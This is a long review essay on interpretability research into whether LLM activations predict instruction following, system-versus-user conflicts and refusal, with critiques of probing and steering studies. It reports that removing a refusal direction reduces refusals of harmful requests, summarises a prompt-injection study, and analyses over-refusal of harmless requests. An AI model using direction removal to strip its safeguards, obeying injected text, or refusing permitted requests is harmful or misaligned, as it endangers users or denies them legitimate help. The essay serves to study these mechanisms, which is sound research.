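In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations predict if it will follow an instruction. They combined five kinds of instruction (include certain words, avoid certain words, use a word a set number of times, leave placeholders, end with a set sentence) with the same 100 writing tasks. Four models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, answered under greedy decoding, and a program checked whether each reply followed the instruction. They then trained a linear probe to predict success from the activations at the end of the prompt.

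The probe's score is the area under the curve, the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure (guessing scores 0.5). It scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on unseen tasks, depending on the model, but between 0.50 and 0.56 on unseen kinds of instruction, with similar results when the set was widened from 5 kinds to 25.

The higher scores may be partly due to the mix of instructions. If a model follows 90% of instructions to include a word and 30% of instructions to avoid one, and a test contains equal numbers of both, a probe that recognises only the kind of instruction would score 0.81. It would score 0.5 on either kind alone. Something similar could have happened here, because the test on new tasks mixed all five kinds and some were much easier for the models. Phi-3, which had the highest score, followed every instruction of one kind. The probe may have failed on new kinds because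 each kind has its own direction, or because it had been detecting the kind of instruction rather than whether the model would follow it.

Adding the probe's direction to the activations raised the success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points, while adding random directions lowered it by 2 to 8. This is some evidence that the direction affects whether the model follows the instruction. Heo and colleagues also found that rewording a prompt changed the activations along this direction more than simplifying the instruction or choosing a more familiar task did. That would help explain why the shop's model lapses on one phrasing and not another, though the comparison used only 20 prompts, one kind of instruction and two models.

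Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, studied a problem close to the shop's. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions in JSON with specified fields, and trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict whether the reply would fit the format. The probes made a prediction only when their confidence was above a cut-off. The researchers set this at the lowest confidence above which 90% of predictions on separate data were right.

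On two of three question sets, the probes' confidence reached the cut-off for at least 8% of the prompts, and at least 84% of those predictions were right. On the third set, it never reached the cut-off. An accuracy of 84% is hard to interpret without the model's ordinary success rate, because if 84% of all replies fitted the format, always predicting success would be just as accurate. The probes did better at predicting whether the model would decline a request. When the prompt told the model to refuse malicious requests, the probes made predictions for 83% of the prompts, and over 90% of those predictions were right.

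Predictions were worse for prompts that led to long replies, which makes sense if the outcome is partly determined during the reply. A weak probe can also miss information that is present in the activations. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), the best probe predicted which ingredients a model would avoid in its recipes with 83.8% accuracy, against a baseline of 77.4%, but the model's own forecasts were right 87.8% of the time.

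### When the system prompt and the user disagree

When two instructions conflict, the question is which one the model will follow. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as JSON against plain prose or present tense against past. They put one of each pair in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, and then swapped them. They tested each conflict with 25 combinations of wording, from bare to insistent, and with 50 tasks. A program determined which instruction each reply followed.

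When only one of the instructions was present, all eight models followed it at least 94% of the time, so lack of ability explains little of their behavior when the instructions conflicted. In those conflicts, the share of replies that obeyed the system prompt ranged from 10% in Llama-3.1-8B to 96%. To isolate the effect of the system prompt, the researchers also put both instructions in the user's message and compared the results. Moving an instruction into the system prompt raised compliance by 45 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B but, contrary to what developers intend, lowered it by 29 points in Llama-3.1-8B.

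The probes had to predict whether each reply would obey the system or the user. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on replies that obeyed the system and the accuracy on replies that obeyed the user, so guessing scores 0.5. For comparison, Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a classifier without activations. Its only inputs were which conflict it was, how each instruction was worded, and which instruction was in the system prompt.

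| Model | Best probe | Surface features alone | Where the best probe read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 | 0.80 | Last token of the prompt |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 | 0.75 | Last token of the reply |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.93 | 0.77 | First token of the reply |

Surface features predict the outcome well because many conflicts nearly always go the same way. The probe's contribution in Llama should therefore be measured from the surface classifier's 0.80 rather than from chance, which makes it 17 points instead of 47. Even 17 may be too high, because the surface classifier had one weight for each conflict and one for which instruction came from the system, but none for combinations of the two. It could not represent a model's tendency to open with "Hello" rather than "Greetings" whoever asks for it, since that tendency makes the system win in one arrangement and the user in the other. A classifier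 with a weight for each combination might close part of the gap. Only the Llama figure supports prediction in the strict sense, because the best probes for the other two models read activations from the reply.

The researchers then steered Llama-3.1-8B on four of the conflicts. They fitted one direction to each conflict and averaged the four. As they added more of this average, the share of coherent replies that obeyed the system prompt rose from 13.2% to 39.5%, 45.6% and then 53.0%, levelling off as the text became repetitive. But the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised the share only to 15.6%.

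The researchers measured the 53.0% on the same four conflicts they used to fit the directions. The checking program also misclassified at least one reply as present tense, when the steered model had avoided the past tense by writing in the future. Two of the eight arrangements hardly responded to steering, including the shop's own case, in which the system prompt asks for JSON and the user asks for plain English.

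### Why a readable signal need not decide

A direction can predict a choice almost perfectly and yet have little influence on it. One reason is that a probe may detect information that the model never uses, such as how chatty a message is, when chatty messages happen to go with broken JSON.

Another reason is that how well a number separates two groups depends on its spread within each group as well as the difference between the group averages. Suppose activations consist of just two numbers, which vary independently. The first differs by 2 on average between replies that obey the system and replies that obey the user, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group. The second differs by only 0.2, but its standard deviation is 0.05. Suppose also that later layers use only the first number.

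In terms of sensitivity, the first number has a d' of 1 and the second a d' of 4. The best-separating direction gives each number a weight equal to its difference divided by its variance:

weight of the first = 2 / 2² = 0.5

weight of the second = 0.2 / 0.05² = 80

This direction classifies 98% of cases correctly, but it points almost entirely along the number the model doesn't use, so a step of length 1 along it changes the first number by about 0.006. The line joining the two group averages classifies only 69% of cases correctly, but a step of the same length along it changes the first number by nearly 1.

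Three standard methods of fitting a probe to Llama-3.1-8B's activations reached accuracies of 0.81, 0.92 and 0.97, but the three directions they found were far from parallel. The directions from the least and most accurate probes were nearly at right angles.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, work out in general what a direction needs in order to affect the output. For a small step along it, the change in the probability of a set of tokens is approximately

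size of step × capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the step changes the model's output scores. Alignment is how well those changes favour the intended tokens over others. Responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the combined probability the intended tokens already have. It is 0.5 when q is 50% and about 0.1 when q is 1%, so a model that is almost certain to reply conversationally is hard to move towards JSON along any direction.

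Because the three factors multiply, a direction has almost no effect if any one of them is close to zero, even if it detects the concept accurately. In tests on 50 concepts and four models, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it. Capacity was concentrated in a few dozen directions out of several thousand, and these varied with context. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to these high-capacity directions, steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while the probes' accuracy at detecting the concept fell by 3%.

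*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), by contrast, offers some evidence that directions that separate the outcomes better are more likely to affect them. It compares three directions for a model's readiness to give way and flip its answer. Removing the direction that scored 0.778 reduced flips by 4.8 percentage points, while removing the other two, which scored 0.632 and 0.710, changed nothing. Three directions are too few to establish a rule, but this finding is compatible with the earlier one if a direction usually has to separate the outcomes well to affect them, but doing so doesn't guarantee an effect.

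If a probe measured the quantity that determines whether a model follows an instruction, steering should have the most effect on cases near the threshold and the least on those far from it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors, found no correlation between the probe's confidence in a case and the effect of steering on it (r = −0.002). This is awkward for a graded account, although the study concerns mistakes rather than disobedience, and a relation that rose and then fell could also produce a correlation near zero. Even so, the result is a warning against treating a probe's output as the evidence the model uses.

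### One shared quantity or many

The graded account's most ambitious premise is that the same quantity applies to different kinds of instruction. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) argue in *How LLMs Follow Instructions* that models have no such universal mechanism and instead use different skills for different instructions. They trained probes on nine tasks in three small models. Some tasks concerned form, such as word count or valid JSON, and others concerned content, such as topic or sentiment.

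1. A general probe, trained on all nine tasks, did worse than probes trained on one task each. Its average accuracy was 0.72 in Llama-3.1-8B, where the nine specialists averaged 0.76. In the other two models the gap was 0.07 and 0.08.
2. Specialist probes transferred well only between some tasks. In Llama, the topic probe scored between 0.78 and 0.87 on sentiment and on avoiding a word, but most pairs did much worse.
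3. Erasing the information that one task's probe relied on usually left the other probes intact. Erasing what the general probe relied on also had little effect on most of them.

The layers differed too. Probes for formal constraints exceeded 0.9 within the first few layers, while those for sentiment and topic peaked later.

This evidence bears less directly on the premise than it appears to, because Rocchetti and Ferrara constructed their failures instead of collecting replies in which the model had disobeyed. They took a reply that was correct for one prompt and attached it to another, so that a good 20-word sentence became a failed answer to a request for five words, and then passed the whole text through the model. Their probes therefore detect whether a text fits an instruction, and the design does not test whether the model would have followed it. The signs that a text fits could differ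 between instructions even if the model had one general disposition to follow them, just as a person who generally does as asked can recognise a sonnet and a valid tax return by different signs.

The design also undermines their conclusion that models do not plan compliance in advance. The probes performed at chance until the reply began, then rose to between 0.85 and 0.95. But a prompt has the same activations whether a fitting or an unfitting reply follows, so no probe could have done better than chance before the reply began.

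The transfer results from the other two studies are harder to rebut because they concern what models actually did. Heo and colleagues' probes performed at chance on new kinds of instruction. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested probes both on the category of conflict they were trained on and on other categories. The average score fell from 0.68 within a category to 0.50 across categories in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.65 to 0.56 in gpt-oss-20b.

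Some evidence does suggest a shared quantity. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, found that conflicts between system and user occupied a different part of the activation space from conflicts involving social cues such as authority. Yet steering with directions built from the social cues made models follow instructions more, regardless of who gave them. The average of four directions that worked in Llama-3.1-8B also looks like a shared quantity, because it brought compliance to 39.5%, while each direction alone reached between 11% and 26% at the same strength. But the average might combine four separate directions that each act on a different conflict. Testing it on a fifth conflict would help distinguish these explanations.

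The evidence is mostly against the premise of one shared quantity, though it does not quite rule it out. Without that premise the graded account explains less, because the developer would need a separate probe and threshold for JSON, length and language instructions, and a reading for one type would not help predict whether the model follows the others.

### Does the reading track the follow rate?

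When a model samples its replies, a reading taken beforehand cannot predict each outcome. The activations for a given prompt are practically the same on every run, because the random choices begin with the first token of the reply. If the shop's prompt gets clean JSON on 14 runs out of 20, no reading at the end of the prompt can distinguish those 14 from the other six. The best it can do is indicate 70%. (For the same reason, if a single prompt does produce two clusters of runs, one with the goal and one without, the clusters can form only after the reply has begun.)

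Several studies report readings that vary with how often a model follows instructions or declines to answer. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that a model followed instructions in embedded text more often when its activations more strongly marked that text as coming from the user. The rate rose from 2% in the lowest group of readings to 70% in the highest. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that, over 1,000 trials, Gemma 27B declined to answer more often as its confidence fell, with a threshold at 38.6%.

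These curves have the shape that the graded account predicts, but they average over many different prompts, which can make an all-or-nothing model look graded. Only repeated runs of the same prompt can distinguish a graded model from an all-or-nothing one.

*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) tests this in models that control robots. For each of 36 instructions, the researchers measured how accurately a probe could locate the instruction's target in the first camera image, then let the robot try 20 times. The robot succeeded more often on instructions with higher probe scores. When the researchers compared two models on the same instructions, higher scores also tended to go with more successes, but the correlation was weak (0.36) and could be due to chance. The success rate also depends on physical skill, since a robot may try to follow an instruction and still fail, for example by dropping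 a cup.

The closest study of language models, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), concerns only ability. The smaller models attempted each of a large set of competition mathematics problems 50 times, and GPT-OSS-20B attempted each 5 times. Probes trained on activations at the end of the prompt predicted the share of correct answers with a rank correlation of 0.40 to 0.64. A predictor that used only the words in the question reached 0.25 to 0.47, and one that used only its length reached 0.19 to 0.30.

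The activations therefore carry graded information about success beyond what the wording provides, though the correlations are moderate. The correlation was lowest when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length before answering, which again suggests that part of the outcome depends on what happens after the prompt. Noise may also contribute, since a rate estimated from five attempts can easily be off by 20 percentage points. The result needs to be tested on instruction following before it is applied there, because a model may represent how hard a sum is without having a comparable measure of how firmly it has registered a request for JSON.

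### What a sound test requires

A test of tracking has to meet four conditions, in addition to the check on ability described earlier.

A test of the graded account should sample each prompt many times, so that follow rates can be compared across prompts. If the simple graded account is right, prompts that the probe puts at 50% would have follow rates over 20 runs with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, from sampling alone. If half of those prompts were instead at 98% and half at 2%, the standard deviation would be about 48 points. With one run per prompt, the two cases would look the same. An imperfect probe would add some scatter to the graded case, so a result in between would be hard to interpret.

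An evaluation of the probe should also hold out whole kinds of instruction from training, so that the probe cannot succeed by recognising a kind whose follow rate it has already learned. Within each kind, the model should still follow instructions in new prompts more often when the probe's reading is higher.

The probe must predict better than surface features, which include at least prompt length and also the combinations of features that a simple classifier leaves out. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that length alone predicted whether a model's program would pass its tests with an area under the curve of 0.657. It therefore removed the linear effect of length from every activation before training its probe, which then reached 0.881. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) preregistered a test of whether activations reveal the path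 that a model did not choose in a simple symbolic world. The probe was right on only 2.0% of the test pairs, while a baseline that used the text and the model's choice was right on 19.5%. Sion notes that this failure shows the limits of one instrument and does not prove that the information is absent.

Finally, the probe's log-odds should match the observed follow rates. The S-shaped curve of the graded account can be rewritten as

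log(P(follow) / (1 − P(follow))) = a(x − k)

so the log-odds of following should rise in a straight line with the evidence x and cross zero at the threshold k. If the rates fall on a straight line with the wrong slope, the probe only needs a new scale. If the line shifts up or down with each new kind of instruction, the threshold has moved, which counts against the account. Such shifts do occur with probes for other properties. Those in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) were reasonably calibrated on some sets of conversations and poorly on others.

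Measures of ranking, such as the area under the curve, cannot detect these errors, because they stay the same if every probability is halved. The Brier score can. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability p and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) uses it to select probes by their fit to individual runs. For a prompt with a true follow rate of q, its expected value is

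(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term comes from the randomness of sampling, which no probe can remove. With a true rate of 70%, a prediction of 70% scores 0.21 and a prediction of 90% scores 0.25. The difference of 0.04 is the probe's own error.

| Study | Reads before the reply | Many runs per prompt | Whole kinds held out | Compared with surface features | Probabilities checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
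| Heo and colleagues | Yes | No, greedy | Yes, near chance | Chance only | No |
| Ashok and May | Yes | No | New datasets only | Chance only | For confident predictions |
| Balp-Straffon and colleagues | Yes in Llama | No | Yes, near chance | Yes | No |
| Rocchetti and Ferrara | Yes, but with supplied replies | No | Yes, mostly weak | Chance only | No |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Yes | Yes, 5 or 50 | No | Yes | Ranking only |

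None of the four studies of instruction following sampled the same prompt repeatedly, so none of them tests tracking. The number of replies needed is not the main obstacle. Balp-Straffon and colleagues collected 102,500 replies to conflicts from each model, one per prompt. If they had used one task instead of 50, they could have run every conflict 50 times in both arrangements and all 25 combinations of wording with the same number of replies.

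## How refusal changes with the strength of an internal signal

A probe can only measure the amount of evidence a prompt produces. With steering, researchers can set that amount themselves and observe how often the model refuses. The experiments described earlier steered models that were given conflicting instructions, but the work on refusal is older and covers many more models.

### The refusal direction and its curve

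Researchers usually compute a refusal direction by averaging. They record the activations at one layer and token for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and subtract:

r = average activation for harmful requests − average activation for harmless requests

Dividing r by its length gives a unit vector, u. A request's evidence, x, is its activation's position along u, so adding m times u to the activation changes x to x + m. A dose-response curve plots the refusal rate against m.

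Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) argued in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in a model's activations is enough to control refusal. They found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model refuse fewer harmful ones.

In signal detection theory, adding m to the signal for every request is equivalent to lowering the threshold by m. Adding such a direction should therefore lower the criterion c by m (in standard deviations) and leave the sensitivity d' unchanged. Adding 0.6 standard deviations would turn model A from the earlier example, which refused 90% of harmful and 20% of harmless requests, into model B, which refused 97% and 40%.

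### Eleven directions

Models also decline requests unrelated to harm, such as a request to transcribe a recording they cannot hear. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven sets of requests in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Seven sets concerned safety or policy. The other four contained requests that were incomplete, had no definite answer, exceeded the model's abilities or treated the model as a person.

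The directions differ between categories. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. In Gemma, it was 0.92 between the directions for hate speech and help with crimes, but only 0.13 between those for core safety and incomplete requests. Sampling error cannot explain these differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same category had cosines of 0.95 or more.

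Yet adding any of the eleven directions made the models refuse more. The table shows the percentage of requests that Gemma refused with two of them.

| Amount added | Crime direction: harmful | Crime direction: harmless | Incomplete-request direction: harmful | Incomplete-request direction: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 | 22 | 94 | 20 |
| 30 | 98 | 66 | 92 | 38 |
| 60 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 47 |
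| 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 88 |

Refusal rises steeply with the strength of the safety directions. At a strength of 30, they made Gemma refuse 56% to 82% of harmless requests, compared with 38% to 40% for the other four directions. At 60, the safety directions made it refuse 96% to 100%, and the other four 47% to 71%.

Directions that raise refusal gradually may act through the same mechanism as those that raise it sharply. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) compares curves by their horizontal displacement, because a ratio of slopes depends on the dose and becomes unreliable near a ceiling. In Gemma, the four gradual directions have cosines of 0.40 to 0.57 with the crime direction, so 60 units along one of them include 24 to 34 units along the crime direction. Steering by 60 units along the gradual directions made Gemma refuse 47% to 71% of harmless requests, while 30 units along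 the crime direction made it refuse 66%. These rates would be expected if all the directions acted through a shared component close to the crime direction. The evidence is thin, though, because there are only four doses, and the core safety direction fits much worse as the shared component.

The directions also affect the reasons models give for refusing. In Gemma, every sampled refusal under the direction from requests that treat the model as a person cited the model's own limits, whereas 88% of refusals under the crime direction cited safety. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where the first direction also produced mostly safety refusals. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions differ more in how the model refuses than in whether it refuses.

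### More refusal without better discrimination

Correct and wrong refusals rose together. With the crime direction, Gemma's accuracy on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests fell from 87% at the lowest dose to 50% at a dose of 60, where it refused everything.

The gap between the two refusal rates, which Joad and colleagues use to measure how selective a direction is, can change even when sensitivity does not. They note that the gap is widest at intermediate strengths, but a threshold moving past two fixed bell curves produces the same pattern. The gap for model A is 70 percentage points, and shifting both curves up by three standard deviations would shrink it to under 2 points without changing d'. Sensitivity therefore has to be calculated from z(H) and z(F).

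At low steering strengths, Llama's results look mostly like a threshold shift. Without steering, it refused 44% of harmful and 26% of harmless requests. At a strength of 1, it refused an average of 55% and 31% across the eleven directions. The threshold (c) fell by 0.22 and discrimination (d') rose by 0.13, a small gain of about five requests in a hundred.

Adding more of the incomplete-request direction made the models worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. As its strength rose from 10 to 60, Gemma's refusals of harmless requests rose from 20% to 47%, while its refusals of harmful ones stayed at 94%. If the direction had only lowered the threshold for refusing, refusals of harmful requests would have risen to 99%. At a strength of 2.5, Llama refused 65% of harmful and 70% of harmless requests, so its refusals had little to do with whether a request was harmful. Neither rate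 was near its ceiling, and a threshold shift alone that brought harmless refusals to 70% would have brought harmful ones to about 85%.

The start of Gemma's curve is uncertain. Joad and colleagues chose test requests so that half of each kind should be refused without steering, and they give 50% as the starting rate for every model. But their figures for unsteered Llama are 44% and 26%, and they list no measured starting rates for Gemma. If Gemma had started at 50%, the weakest steering along a refusal direction would have cut its wrong refusals by about half. More likely, the selection did not match Gemma's behavior.

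### How many directions refusal needs

"One direction" can mean that one direction is enough to control refusal or that only one such direction exists. Evidence contradicts the second claim. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions, which are infinite families in which every member can cause refusal.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions are needed to both raise and lower refusal while keeping the text coherent. They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and more directions added little. But when the model was instructed to refuse everything, even five directions did not give reliable control.

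The second result may reflect how Wang and colleagues found the directions. For safety refusals, they compared activations at the end of harmful and harmless prompts, before the model had replied. For instructed refusals, they compared activations at the end of finished replies, some refusing and some helpful. The directions for instructed refusals may therefore represent that a refusal has just been written, rather than whatever causes the model to refuse. Their cross-test is more convincing. The directions that controlled safety refusals had little effect on instructed ones, which suggests that a model following an instruction to refuse everything relies on something else.

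Refusals for lack of knowledge appear closer to safety refusals. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four similar requests: one about something invented, one harmful, and an answerable counterpart to each. They computed a direction for each type of refusal in three models and in retrained versions of those models. At the layer where the two directions were closest, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79.

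Son and colleagues also report that the component common to both directions makes up 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length. They define this component as the line halfway between the two directions, so its share depends only on the angle between them and adds no information beyond the cosines. The share would be 0.71 even for directions at right angles.

Probes transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than the other way round, an asymmetry that cosines cannot measure. Probes trained on safety refusals were right 80% to 86% of the time on knowledge refusals, but probes trained on knowledge refusals were right only 58% to 63% of the time on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. A probe trained on knowledge refusals can perhaps succeed by recognising invented names, which would not help it identify harmful requests.

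Son and colleagues propose that models "commit" to refusing through a shared component and specify the grounds in later layers. The shared direction favours words such as "sorry" over words such as "sure". The difference between the two directions separates words about availability from words about law and privacy. The two types of refusal diverge most in the last layers, but the measure of divergence does not correct for activation size, which usually grows from layer to layer.

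Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, added ambiguous questions as a third reason to decline. In Qwen3-4B, steering with the direction for one reason also changed how often the model declined for the other two. They built pairs of questions that differed only in the phrase that gave a reason to decline, and the resulting directions had consistently larger effects than directions from unrelated sets. Averages over unrelated sets also pick up differences in topic and style, which can make two refusal directions look further apart than they are. Computing both directions with the same harmless set, as Joad and colleagues did for most of theirs, can make them look closer than they are.

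Joad and colleagues looked for the shared component with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features out of 16,384. For each set of requests, they listed the 1,000 features that best separated refusals from answers. They report that 878 to 893 features, depending on the layer, appear on all eleven lists. Those counts cannot be right, since some pairs of lists share only 731 features, but the overlap is still large.

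These findings support the idea that safety refusals, and probably refusals based on missing knowledge, depend on one shared quantity, while further directions determine the reason the model gives. The graded account is compatible with this because its threshold applies to the sum. Instructed refusals fit less easily and may need a separate threshold.

### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

A direction that separates harmful from harmless requests might represent the model's estimate of harm, its readiness to refuse, or both. These are hard to tell apart in ordinary tests, where the model usually refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore used harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They checked whether the activations for these requests were closer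 to those for refused harmful requests or to those for answered harmless ones.

At the last token of the request, the misjudged cases grouped by harmfulness, so a harmless request that the model went on to refuse still grouped with the harmless ones. At the last token of the whole input, after the markers that end the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. In Llama 2, the directions at these two tokens were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1.

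Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request makes a model refuse it, so refusal rates cannot show that the two directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as how to make a cake, the model's answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally did not.

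The first half of this result is strong, because a harmfulness direction that merely promoted words of refusal would have favoured "No". The second half is weaker, because "No" is itself a word of refusal, and the refusal direction might favour it whatever the model's estimate of harm. When Zhao and colleagues added the refusal direction to a request about making a bomb, the answer changed from "Certainly" to "No". Replying to a reader of their online summary, they agreed that the direction may elicit words of refusal rather than a decision to decline.

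If the two signals are separate, the evidence for harm and the evidence for refusing are different quantities:

readiness to refuse = evidence of harm + other influences

The model refuses when its readiness exceeds the threshold. The other influences might include an attached image, the tone of the message or an added refusal direction. An influence that is the same for every request shifts the criterion, as measured against the evidence of harm. An influence that varies at random between requests acts as noise and lowers the sensitivity of refusals:

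d' of refusals = (d' of the harm signal) / √(1 + s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the other influences, relative to that of the harm signal. Suppose the harm signal has a d' of 3 and s is 1. The refusals then have a d' of 2.12, the same as model A's. Refusing on the harm signal alone, with the threshold midway, would catch 93% of harmful requests at the cost of 7% of harmless ones.

A model can detect harm accurately and still make poor refusal decisions, in which case training it to recognize harm better would not help much. *HARC* (2026) describes training that instead ties the model's internal harmfulness direction to its refusal direction. The size of the problem in a given model could be measured with d', which indicates how well a signal separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Comparing the d' of a harmfulness probe with the d' of the model's refusals on the same requests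 would show how much of that separation is lost when the model decides whether to refuse.

### From steering to natural failures

None of the dose-response curves shows that models fail in ordinary use because the internal signal is too strong or too weak. Barez and colleagues use refusal to illustrate that adding a direction tests for a causal effect but may not reveal the whole mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls a direction that has such an effect a control handle. A handle may mix several concepts or work through a route that the model does not normally use.

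*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that steering can make later layers process activations unlike any they received in training. A large addition can also weaken an activation's original content, because many models rescale each activation to a standard length before the next layer processes it. If an activation of length 10 receives an addition of length 30 at right angles to it, its original content reaches the next layer at about a third of its usual strength. A model steered this strongly may refuse partly because its later layers receive only a weak signal of the request.

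The effect of steering depends on the direction of the step as well as its size. If natural activations lie on a curved surface, a straight line between two of them leaves the surface. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) therefore compares ordinary straight-line steering with steps that follow the surface.

When a behavior increases and then declines as steering gets stronger, it is a sign that the steering is disrupting the model. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a study of steered personas, the intended trait peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence fell throughout. Refusal can also decline. When Joad and colleagues steered Llama with directions built from autoencoder features, raising the strength from 1.0 to 1.2 lowered refusals of harmful requests from 97% to 77% with the direction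 for incomplete requests and from 96% to 83% with the one for professional advice. With the crime features at 1.2, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 98% of harmless ones. Moving a threshold along a single scale of evidence would not make the model refuse harmless requests more often than harmful ones. Itai and colleagues excluded the early layers from their analysis because steering there often reduced the text to repetition.

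Researchers can check whether steering pushes activations outside their usual range or disrupts the model in general. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that steered activations stayed within the range of natural variation across 3,000 trials, in both direction and length. Interventions at a neighbouring token disturbed the activations about as much but had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption did not cause the steering effect.

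Even a dose within the normal range leaves open the main question of whether natural differences in evidence are large enough to produce the failures. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for an estimate. The study placed a statement of distress before otherwise unchanged requests. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 18.2% to 21.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.7% to 22.9% in Qwen3-8B. The activations for these requests also moved towards refusal, by 0.16 and 0.21 standard deviations respectively.

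The steering results don't support the conclusion that the shift caused the refusals. Miao and colleagues measured the log-odds of a refusing first word against a complying one. The direction should account for a change equal to the effect of adding one standard deviation of it, multiplied by the size of the natural shift.

| Model | Effect of adding one standard deviation | Natural shift | Predicted change in log-odds | Observed change with distress |
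|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 3.23 |

If the effect of steering is proportional to its strength, the direction accounts for about 14% of the change in refusal in Llama and 3% in Qwen. Adding a full standard deviation along the direction left Qwen's refusal rate at 5.7%, although distress quadrupled the rate with a shift only a fifth as large. Reversing that shift in Qwen removed only 2.6 of the 17.2 percentage points that distress had added, or 4.2 points when Miao and colleagues used a broader set of directions.

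Two features of the study could make the direction look less important than it is. Miao and colleagues steered only one layer at the last token of the input, whereas distress can affect the model at every later token and layer. They also counted any reply without a substantive answer as a refusal. This included replies that offered comfort and ignored the question, and a direction for declining might not affect those replies.

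Comparing two curves on the same scale would give better evidence. One plots the refusal rate of unsteered requests against their natural position along the direction, and the other plots the refusal rate of requests steered to the same positions. If the direction carries the evidence that the model uses, the curves should coincide. If the steered curve is flatter, natural position predicts refusal mainly because it correlates with something else that affects refusal.

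A second test would use actual failures, in which a model answers a harmless request in one wording but refuses it in another. Researchers would shift the answered wording's activation along the direction to match the refused wording's position, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The share of answers that became refusals would estimate how much of this failure the direction explains. That share probably depends on what causes the failure, since a refusal direction predicted a little over half of the effect of a blank image in Qwen3-VL-8B but almost none of the effect of distress in Qwen3-8B.

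## How competing instructions and context add up

A prompt usually contains more than one influence on the reply. The shop's model, for example, receives the developer's instruction, a chatty customer message and perhaps twenty earlier exchanges that all ended in clean JSON. A graded account therefore needs a rule for combining them into a single measure of evidence. The simplest candidate is addition, with each influence contributing a fixed amount to the log-odds of following the instruction.

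### Why evidence adds in log-odds

Suppose an observer must decide whether a situation calls for JSON or for chat, and starts with odds of 1 to 4 against JSON. One cue is three times as likely in JSON situations as in chat situations, and an unrelated cue is twice as likely. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by each ratio:

odds = 1/4 × 3 × 2 = 1.5

which is a probability of 60%. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

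log-odds = −1.39 + 1.10 + 0.69 = 0.41 (the terms are rounded)

This works only if the cues are independent once the situation is known. A second copy of the same sentence depends on the first, so its ratio is close to 1 and it adds almost nothing.

A language model's log-odds can add even if the model doesn't reason like this observer. Each token's output score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final activation, so if two changes add in that activation, their effects on the gap between two tokens' scores also add. Experiments are needed to determine whether influences from different parts of a prompt reach the final layer without interfering with each other.

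Converting the sum back into a probability gives the S-shaped curve of the graded account. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a follow rate from 5% to 12.5%, from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to only 98%. The same influence can therefore look strong in one prompt and ineffective in another.

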